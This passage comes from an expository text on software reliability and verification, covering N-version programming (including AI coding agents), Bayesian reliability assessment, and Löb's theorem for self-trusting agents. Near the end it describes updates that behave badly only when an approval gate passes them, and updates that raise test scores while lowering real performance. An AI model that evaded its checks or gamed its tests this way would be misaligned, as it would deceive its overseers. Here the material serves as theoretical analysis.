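| Hamming's scheme with overall parity | 4 | Corrects it | Detects them |
| Three copies and a vote | 8 | Corrects it | Corrects them, unless they hit the same place in two copies |

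All four methods protect a number only after it has been stored. If a faulty processor counts 10 bottles instead of 11, the memory will preserve the wrong count. The robot has to do the calculation more than once, preferably on different processors, to catch mistakes in it.

With three processors, it can again take a vote. Suppose that each gets one route in 10,000 wrong and that their errors are independent. For a majority to be wrong, at least two must fail on the same route, which happens with probability

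$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

where *p* is 0.0001. Even this overstates the danger, because two failing processors would usually produce different wrong routes. The robot would then have three different answers and could stop and ask for help.

The calculation no longer holds if the processors share a fault. Three Pentiums would all have returned 1.33374, and three copies of the planner would all cut the same corner if the planning method were wrong. Using processors from different manufacturers would avoid a shared design mistake, but an error in the map would still affect all of them. The program or circuit that counts the votes can also fail, so engineers keep it simple or use several.

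Voting also drains a robot's battery faster, because three processors use about three times as much power as one. The robot would use far less power if it planned each route once and ran its short route-checking program on a second processor.

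## How much confidence remains after verification

Suppose the robot's engineers write a safety report on the planner. From the proof and the hardware figures, they calculate that it will produce an unsafe route on one trip in a billion. Their manager should not adopt that number, because it is right only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the correction. Write *X* for an unsafe route and *A* for "the argument is sound":

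$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

The engineers have estimated only *P*(*X* | *A*). If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a planner with a flawed argument behind it would produce an unsafe route on one trip in a hundred, then:

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

The total is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the engineers' figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering their figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

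The correction matters only when the claimed probability is very small. If the engineers had claimed a failure rate of 10%, the same doubts would have changed it to 9.99%. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk just as easily as understate it, but when the claimed probability is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

### Adding up the doubts

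Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance of a flaw in parts, by asking separately about the background theory, the model and the calculations. For a verified program, the engineers can use the parts of the trusted base. Suppose that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the specification is wrong in some way that matters, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the checker accepted an invalid proof, and a 1 in a million chance that a hardware error corrupts the route on a given trip. (These figures are invented.) If the three are independent, the chance that at least one has gone wrong is:

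$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.9999 \times 0.999999 \approx 0.0101$$

| What the engineers improve | Chance that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0100% |
| They make the hardware perfect | 1.0099% |
| They make the checker perfect | 1.0001% |
| They make both perfect | 1.0000% |
| They halve the doubt about the specification | 0.5100% |

The chance that at least one part is wrong is close to the largest of the three figures, whether or not the errors are independent. It can't be lower than that figure or higher than the sum of all three, 1.0101%.

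A wrong specification makes only some routes unsafe. If it affected one trip in 1,000, it would add only about one in 100,000 to the risk of the next trip. The specification is right or wrong from the start, but the hardware can fail on any trip, so the chance of at least one corrupted route grows to about 1% over 10,000 trips. For a robot with a long working life, better hardware could be worth the money after all.

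### The probability of perfection

Engineers usually describe a program's reliability by how often it fails. For a very simple program, they can also ask how likely it is never to fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this the probability that the program is "perfect", meaning it would never fail in a way that matters, however long it ran. They avoid the word "correct" because a correct program may still meet a faulty specification. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) add that nobody can be certain a program is perfect, which is why they want a probability.

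The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems. Either one can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it could plausibly have no design faults. Call the complicated channel *A* and the simple one *B*. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that *A* fails on a given demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that *B* is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby derive a limit on the risk in three steps:

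1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and *B* can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect *B*, that it fails whenever *A* does. The system then fails exactly when *A* fails and *B* is imperfect.
3. *B* is either perfect or imperfect on every demand alike, so its imperfection gives no information about whether *A* will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

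$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels that each fail occasionally would be a mistake, because some demands are harder than others. If one channel fails on a demand, that demand is more likely to be hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it too.

The third step assumes that the assessor knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, but real assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. For example, if *A* fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system was for, and so trust *B* less. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability *C* to the channels sharing a fault, and assuming that the system always fails if they do. The limit becomes roughly *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. With plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*<sub>A</sub>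 and 10⁻² for *p*<sub>B</sub>, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would shrink to 10⁻⁸, but *C* would keep the limit just over 10⁻⁵.

The robot's planner could be channel *A*, and the short program that checks each route against the map could be channel *B*. But both use the same definition of "blocked". If there is a 1 in 100 chance that this definition is dangerously wrong, *C* is 0.01 and the second program hardly lowers the limit. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that a monitor check something close to the safety of the whole system, rather than the detailed requirements of one component. The robot's monitor might check whether anything is standing within a metre of its path.

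A single design mistake can disable both a system and the alarm meant to reveal its failure. In 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one in control had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy, and this mistake disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

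### Programs written by separate teams

The engineers could instead ask several teams to write planners from the same specification, and let the programs vote. Voting works as well as the formula for processors predicts only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, who did not discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

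Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

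Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students argued that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In one of their own studies, developers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the study had tested for independence. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics worked on, did test for it and reached the same result as Knight and Leveson's.

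A stricter process might still reduce the number of shared faults, but the critics had no data showing that it would. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that voting is useless. In their experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the recorded rates, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million.

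In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

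Most of the failing programs contained the same geometry error. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of that first average, and the other 47 averaged 173. Voting protected the groups well against one bad program but much less well against the mistake that many programs shared. A software agent that had its reasoning checked by programs from other AI models should therefore expect some of the same mistakes in all of them.

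### How much testing can establish

Testing the finished planner avoids questions about the specification and the checker, because it shows how the whole system behaves. But Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that aircraft need. If a flight-control program may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it must run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

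Engineers might try to avoid the wait by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to the records of six real programs. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Engineers can also build several moderately reliable programs and multiply their failure rates, which again requires that the failures be independent. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. The engineers would probably see none and claim a joint failure rate a thousand times too low.

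These waiting times apply to programs that must run at their normal speed. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could test a slow system quickly if each test took much less time than the interval between real demands. The robot's planner is closer to such a system. At a tenth of a second per simulated order, a billion orders would take about three years on one computer, or a little over a day on a thousand. But the simulated orders would have to resemble real ones, and the testers would need a way to recognise an unsafe route. If nobody thought to put people in the simulated aisles, a billion tests would not reveal that the planner ignores them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that doing so is always practical.

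### Starting from the worst prior

A Bayesian assessor can combine a limited number of tests with other evidence, such as a proof, but needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a detailed prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that agrees with them, and uses the one that gives the worst result.

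Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, studied a simple case in which the assessor has some credence *p* that the program is perfect and no opinion about how often it fails if it isn't. Suppose that the planner completes 1,000 trips without a failure, and the engineers want to know the chance that it will complete another 1,000. Let *u* be the chance that an imperfect planner would complete 1,000 trips. Assuming that trips succeed or fail independently, Bayes' rule gives:

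$$P(\text{next 1,000} \mid \text{first 1,000}) = \frac{p + (1-p)u^2}{p + (1-p)u}$$

The engineers don't know *u*, so they use the value that makes the result lowest. If *p* is 0.9, that value is about 0.49, which corresponds to a planner that fails about once in 1,400 trips. A much worse planner would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably complete the next 1,000 trips as well.

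| Credence in perfection before the trips (*p*) | Lowest chance of another 1,000 trips without failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 |
| 0.99 | 0.9975 |

The top row looks absurdly pessimistic because it allows for a planner that fails on almost every trip but has been extraordinarily lucky. The engineers have stated no belief that would rule out such a planner.

This caution requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many successes a program needs before an assessor can be 99% confident that it will handle the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 successes in a row are enough. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate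 may need 46,861. A single failure rules out perfection, so in the simple case above, the lowest chance would drop to zero, and the engineers would need further beliefs about imperfect planners to say anything useful.

Even this method can be too optimistic if used carelessly. No single prior is the worst for every purpose, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which the worst prior for one question leads to an overly favourable answer to another. The method also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. The robot's trips are probably correlated, since it carries similar crates down the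 same aisles every day.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these methods need an estimate of how likely the argument, the specification or the program is to be flawed, and the record of similar work can help supply one. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, even though the arithmetic was simple and lives depended on it. Both figures come from outside software, but they suggest that a one in a billion chance of a flawed argument is not believable.

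In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues propose judging verified programs by the history of earlier systems of the same kind. Suppose the robot's engineers have verified 20 similar programs, and none has ever failed. If they started with a uniform prior for the share of such programs that are perfect, their credence that the next one is perfect should be 21/22, or about 95%. They would need 98 flawless programs to reach 99%. Few teams have verified that many similar programs, and none can be sure that the old ones will never fail, so even the 1 in 100 doubt about the specification is partly a judgement.

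Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors could credibly put the chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, though they admit that nobody has experience of making such estimates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain necessary. More data doesn't always reduce the need for it. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle moves to new conditions and handles 200 situations there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the old conditions raises confidence in its safety only from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. The assessor's initial assumptions, including how far the old conditions resemble the new ones, determine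 that limit.

Errors that nobody has thought of are the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument at a higher level. A historical record can help because it includes every failure, even those nobody expected, so engineers can use the overall rate without listing the causes. But this works only while new errors arise in much the same way as old ones. Before 2026, Lean's record came mostly from people who made honest mistakes, so it was a poor guide to what would happen when AI systems searched for any proof that the kernel would accept.

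Regulators sometimes allow for unforeseen errors by limiting how reliable they will accept a system to be. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence. Nobody has measured the doubt this limit represents, but it stops engineers from multiplying small probabilities together to claim a failure probability of one in a billion.

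### What the proof is worth

Verification can still make a large difference to these figures. Suppose the engineers would give an unverified planner a 0.5 probability of being perfect, and the proof and a careful review of the specification raise this to 0.99. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the highest chance of a failure in the next 1,000 falls from 17% to 0.25%. An unverified planner would need about 110,000 trips without a failure to reach the same 0.25% bound.

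The proof also changes what the engineers should work on next, because most of the remaining doubt is now about the specification rather than the planner's code. A week spent looking for situations that the specification leaves out, such as a person in the aisle, would probably reduce the risk more than a week spent running the proof through another checker.

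## Whether a reasoner can prove its own soundness

The engineers might hope to remove their doubt about the proof checker by having it prove its own soundness. Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 rule out part of this, but a proof checker can still prove a good deal about its own program. The same mathematics also creates problems for any agent that acts only on what it can prove.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

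The theorems concern a formal theory *T*, which is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. A mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms, and *T* must contain enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so "*T* proves this formula" becomes a claim about numbers. Writing out that claim takes a long series of definitions, which Paulson (2021) compares to a computer program many pages long in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*.

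Gödel's first theorem is that if *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a true sentence that *T* can neither prove nor disprove. His second is that if *T* is consistent, it cannot prove *Con*(*T*), the sentence that expresses its consistency. A theory that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent, as Paulson notes in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency because it proves every sentence.

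In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a stronger result. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if *T* proves □φ → φ ("if *T* proves φ, then φ is true"), then *T* proves φ. In other words, *T* can vouch for its own proofs of φ only when it can prove φ anyway. The proof relies on four facts:

- If *T* proves φ, then *T* also proves □φ, because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation.
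- *T* proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), because anyone with proofs of φ → χ and of φ can join them into a proof of χ.
- *T* proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact carried out inside *T*.
- For any φ there is a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Roughly, ψ means "if *T* proves this very sentence, then φ".

Let φ be "route 17 is legal", and suppose that the robot reasons in *T* and has somehow proved □φ → φ. It can then continue as follows:

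1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because a proof of ψ can be turned into a proof of the right-hand side of step 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by splitting the implication inside step 3.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact.
6. □ψ → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from steps 6 and 1.
8. ψ, because step 7 is exactly what ψ means.
9. □ψ, because the robot has just proved ψ.
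10. φ, from steps 7 and 9.

The robot has proved that route 17 is legal without looking at the map. The argument uses the assumption only at step 7, and no step depends on what φ is about.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". The assumption then becomes "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "*T* does not prove 0 = 1", or *Con*(*T*). By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves 0 = 1. Paulson (2013) published machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, and Janis Bailitis later added a machine-checked proof of Löb's theorem.

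### An agent that acts only on what it proves

Suppose the engineers let the robot set off only after it has proved, in *T*, that its route is legal. If the robot also adopted the rule "whatever I prove is true" for every proof it will ever make, including those that use the rule, it would have □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every φ, including both that route 17 is legal and that it is illegal.

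If *T* is sound, the robot can safely adopt a more modest rule by adding "whatever *T* proves is true" as a new axiom, which gives it a stronger theory, *T*′. But the axiom covers only proofs in *T*, so the robot still has no general assurance that whatever *T*′ proves is true.

Whether a reasoner can prove its own soundness matters most for an agent that can rewrite itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. An agent that insists on proof can't approve a successor on the grounds that the successor believes only what it proves in the theory the agent itself uses. It could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, but if every generation did the same, each could prove less than the one before.

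Weaver (2013) explains in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that the obstacle also appears without any rewriting. Suppose the computer in the dispatch office looks for proofs for the robot, using the same theory *T*, and reports that it has proved route 17 legal. The robot knows that the computer works correctly, so it knows that *T* proves the route legal, but it can't conclude from this that the route is legal. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. The robot can even have this problem with its own work, if it has a short proof that a proof exists but the proof itself is too long to write out.

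The engineers can fix both cases by changing the robot's instructions so that a proof of □φ permits whatever a proof of φ would. Two harder cases remain. The robot might prove "either φ, or *T* proves φ", which ought to be enough, without being able to prove either half. Or it might need to know that every route in an endless timetable is legal, but be able to prove only that *T* proves each one legal.

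Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can always make that last step, from "each claim is provable" to "all the claims are true". One example is the list of claims "proof number 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "proof number 2 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. *T* can prove that each of these is provable in *T*, because either the numbered proof doesn't end in 0 = 1, which a calculation can confirm, or it does, in which case *T* is inconsistent and proves everything. If *T* could prove from this that all the claims are true, it would have proved its own consistency.

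Telling the robot to ignore the words "*T* proves" wherever they occur also fails. *T* can prove "if *T* proves its own consistency, then *T* proves 0 = 1". Removing "*T* proves" from both places leaves "if *T* is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false for any consistent *T*.

### Logics that avoid the obstacle

Weaver's own solution replaces provability with *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not that justification is a formal proof in a particular theory. His system can infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but it has no general principle for inferring φ from "φ is assertible". It proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. This isn't quite the same as proving its consistency, so it doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

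The system also avoids a contradiction from the sentence *L*, "*L* is not assertible". If *L* holds, then *L* is assertible, which contradicts what *L* means, so *L* is false. In ordinary logic, it would follow that *L* is assertible after all, which would lead to a contradiction. Weaver prevents this by giving up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. He proves that if the original theory's axioms are true, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

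The engineers could then let the robot act on any route whose legality it has proved *assertible*, which handles all the cases above. But the robot still can't prove that assertible claims are true. The engineers have decided for it that such claims are good enough to act on, and their decision relies on a consistency proof that assumes the original axioms are true.

The obstacle is not confined to proofs. In *Logicians who reason about themselves*, Raymond Smullyan observed that reasoners who believe things closely parallel theories that prove things, and Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this to the standard logics of belief. Read □φ as "the robot believes φ". The usual logic has the robot believe all logical truths, believe what follows from its beliefs, and believe that it believes whatever it does believe. Those are the first three facts in Löb's proof.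 It also includes an axiom that the robot never believes a contradiction. If the robot can form sentences about its own beliefs, as ψ requires, the result is a disaster:

1. The robot does not believe 0 = 1, by the axiom.
2. So "if the robot believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is true, because its first half is false.
3. Step 2 is a theorem of the logic, so the robot believes it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the robot believes 0 = 1.

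The standard logics of knowledge fail in the same way, because they include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Forbidding self-referring sentences would avoid the problem, but Ahrenbach thinks it would make the logics useless for human-like agents. He adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge as something everyone knows and everyone knows to be common knowledge. Logicians have consistent logics of common knowledge, however, which weakens his example. The problem comes from sentences like ψ, in which the agent's belief in the sentence is a condition for something else.

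Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up one of the axioms. If that is the axiom about believing that one believes, the robot might believe that a crate is complete without believing that it believes this, which is a strange limitation for a program that can read its own memory.

### Being 99% sure of oneself

An agent that reasons by probability doesn't have to be certain that its conclusions are true. The online essay *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* asks whether this gets around Löb's theorem. It imagines an AI that could save energy by swapping its deduction engine for a program that calls statements true or false at random. To see why it shouldn't make the swap, the AI apparently needs to believe that the engine's conclusions tend to be true.

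A commenter replied that the engine could predict that random decisions would turn out badly. The essay's author answered with an example in which an engine works out that one box contains a nickel and another means death. To show that it is useful for such choices, the engine would have to prove "if I conclude that the first box is better, then it is better". By Löb's theorem, it would then conclude that the first box is better whatever the boxes contained.

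The essay defines self-trust as a belief in one's own calibration. For any claim φ and any credence *p*, the agent's probabilities should satisfy

$$P(\text{my credence in } \varphi \text{ is } p, \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is true}) = p \times P(\text{my credence in } \varphi \text{ is } p)$$

When *p* is 1, this makes the agent certain that anything it is certain of is true, and Löb's proof seems to apply again. The essay therefore suggests letting the multiplier on the right be anything from *p* − 0.01 to *p* + 0.01, and raises the question of whether an agent could consistently believe that.

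Löb's proof, at least, no longer works. If □φ means "I am certain of φ", the agent may reach ψ in step 8 with a credence of only 0.99, because it has a credence of only 0.99 in step 1. Step 9 then fails, because the agent isn't certain of ψ. The proof also fails if □φ means "my credence in φ is at least 0.99". An agent with a credence of 0.99 in both φ → χ and φ might have a credence of only 0.98 in χ, so the second fact fails.

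Blocking one route to a contradiction doesn't prove that there are no others. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) gave a consistency proof for a related kind of self-knowledge in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They considered an agent that assigns probabilities to every sentence of a language in which it can also describe those probabilities. Their reflection principle is that, for any fractions *a* and *b*,

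$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \quad \text{then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

If an agent has a credence of 0.44 that a crate is incomplete, it is thus certain that this credence lies between 0.43 and 0.45, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.44. The paper proves that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence. Such an agent also meets an approximate version of the self-respect principle.

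The agent's self-knowledge still has a flaw, which shows up with the sentence *G*, "my credence in *G* is less than 1":

1. If its credence in *G* were less than 1, the principle would make it certain of that fact.
2. That fact is what *G* means, so its credence in *G* would be 1, which is a contradiction.
3. Its credence in *G* is therefore exactly 1.
4. It is then certain that its credence in *G* is less than 1, which is false.

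The error is smaller than any positive fraction, since the agent is also certain that its credence in *G* is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on. But the error means that the agent can't be certain both that it is coherent and that it obeys the reflection principle. If it were certain of both, it could apply the principle to its belief in step 4 and reach a contradiction.

A larger limitation is that the proof shows that a suitable assignment exists without giving a way to calculate it. No program could calculate one, because coherence requires probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything the axioms refute. Another is that the principle concerns whether a reasoner knows its own credences, not whether the evidence supports them, so a robot could be sure that its credence was about 0.44 when the evidence supported 0.9.

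*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a program that a computer could run in principle. The program treats its credences as market prices. A ticket on a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price is the program's credence in that claim. Simulated traders bet against the program, and the prices must develop so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader could make such profits by exploiting a lasting pattern in the program's mistakes, so the program must eventually correct the pattern.

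One consequence is a form of self-trust. Write *P*<sub>n</sub> for the credences on day *n* and *P*<sub>m</sub> for those on some later day that the program can calculate. Then, roughly,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the program supposes that its later credence in φ will be above 0.9, then on that supposition its present credence in φ is at least about 0.9, and any shortfall disappears as *n* grows. (The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off, because a sharp one would allow paradoxical sentences like *G*.) The program also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even when that length grows very fast from day to day. Its credence that no proof of any length does so stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms don't prove it.

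This is the closest result to what the essay asked for, and it fits how people come to trust mathematics, through long experience without contradictions. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so the robot couldn't tell whether its self-trust was justified yet. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. And the theorem covers only the algorithm, so it doesn't rule out errors by a hot processor running it.

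### Systems that are accurate and trusted

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted by people and capable of human-level reasoning, under strict definitions of all three. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem a person can provably solve.

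The proof uses a program, *G*, that runs the system on the question of whether *G* always halts. If the system outputs "yes", *G* runs forever. Otherwise *G* stops at once. An accurate system can't output "yes", because *G* would then run forever. So *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this, but the system itself has to output "don't know". This version assumes that the system always finishes, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without that assumption.

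How alarming this is depends on the definitions. The people's proof assumes, without proving, that the system is accurate. The system could prove everything else in the argument, including "if I am accurate, then *G* halts". So the people don't necessarily reason better than the system. They have an extra premise, which may be false, as Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge when they say that trust can be mistaken. If the engineers are 99.9% confident that the system is accurate, the argument only justifies being at least 99.9% confident that *G* halts.

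The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a single failure disqualifies a system. People would fail a similar test. If someone asks Maria, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", she can't answer correctly. If she says "no", the right answer was "yes", and if she says "yes", it was "no". If she stays silent, everyone else can see that the right answer is "no". Nobody would conclude that Maria can't reason as well as other people. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior overall. They add that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

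The theorem also extends to systems that are only calibrated, but under an unusual definition of calibration. Whenever such a system gives an answer with some probability, that probability must be within 0.25 of the true one for each individual program. A system could be wrong about *G* and still be calibrated in the ordinary sense if it was right often enough about other programs.

A version with a time limit is closer to engineering. For any time limit, there is a program that provably doesn't halt within it, and the proof is short. But an accurate system that runs for much less than the limit has to answer "don't know" about that program, though it could find the answer with more time.

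Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use the same technique without any assumption about trust. They define a gate as a program that always finishes and either approves or rejects a proposed update to an agent. An update can run the gate on itself, then behave badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. So no gate can approve every improvement and nothing else, even if it decides partly at random.

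The theorem doesn't rule out a safe gate, since one that rejects everything never approves a bad update. Moser and colleagues also show that both guarantees hold again if the gate judges a limited number of updates by a test of limited length. But the guarantees then apply to the test score. The researchers construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the agent's true performance.

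### The logic and the program that implements it

The robot's engineers have two narrower questions about their proof checker: whether its logic is consistent, and whether the program follows the rules of that logic. Gödel's second theorem applies only to the consistency of the logic. The claim that the program accepts only proofs that follow the rules is an ordinary statement about a program, much like the claim that the planner avoids blocked squares.

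| Claim about a checker for the theory *T* | Can anyone prove it in *T*, if *T* is consistent? |
|---|---|
| The checker's code accepts only proofs that follow the rules of *T* | Nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents it |
| *T* never proves a contradiction | No, a proof needs assumptions that go beyond *T* |
| Everything the code accepts is true | No, for the same reason |
| This computer runs the code correctly | No, because it is a claim about a physical object |

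Mathematicians can supply the extra assumptions that a consistency proof needs. Paulson (2021) points out in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?* that people would not use a theory unless they thought it consistent, so an axiom that implies the theory's consistency is easy to justify. A proof assistant can handle the new axiom like any other.

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison tried this on a real proof assistant. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code and implements higher-order logic (HOL). Earlier HOL systems had mistakes in both their logic and their code. One had a faulty rule for definitions. Others had a correct rule, but their code confused two variables with the same name, which could turn a function that ignores its input into one that returns it.

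Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so he proved two slightly different results. He first added an axiom to HOL and used the extended logic to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent. He then used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of a weaker logic that lacks the axiom of infinity, which guarantees that there are infinitely many objects.

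A consistency proof usually works by finding a *model*, a collection of objects in which all the axioms are true, since no contradiction can be true of anything. The axiom of infinity affects how large that model must be. Without it, the model can be built from a single object, and every collection in it is finite. Adding the axiom means the model must include the natural numbers, the collection of all sets of natural numbers, the collection of all sets of those, and so on without end. Ordinary HOL can't prove that anything is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison's extra axiom asserts that something is.

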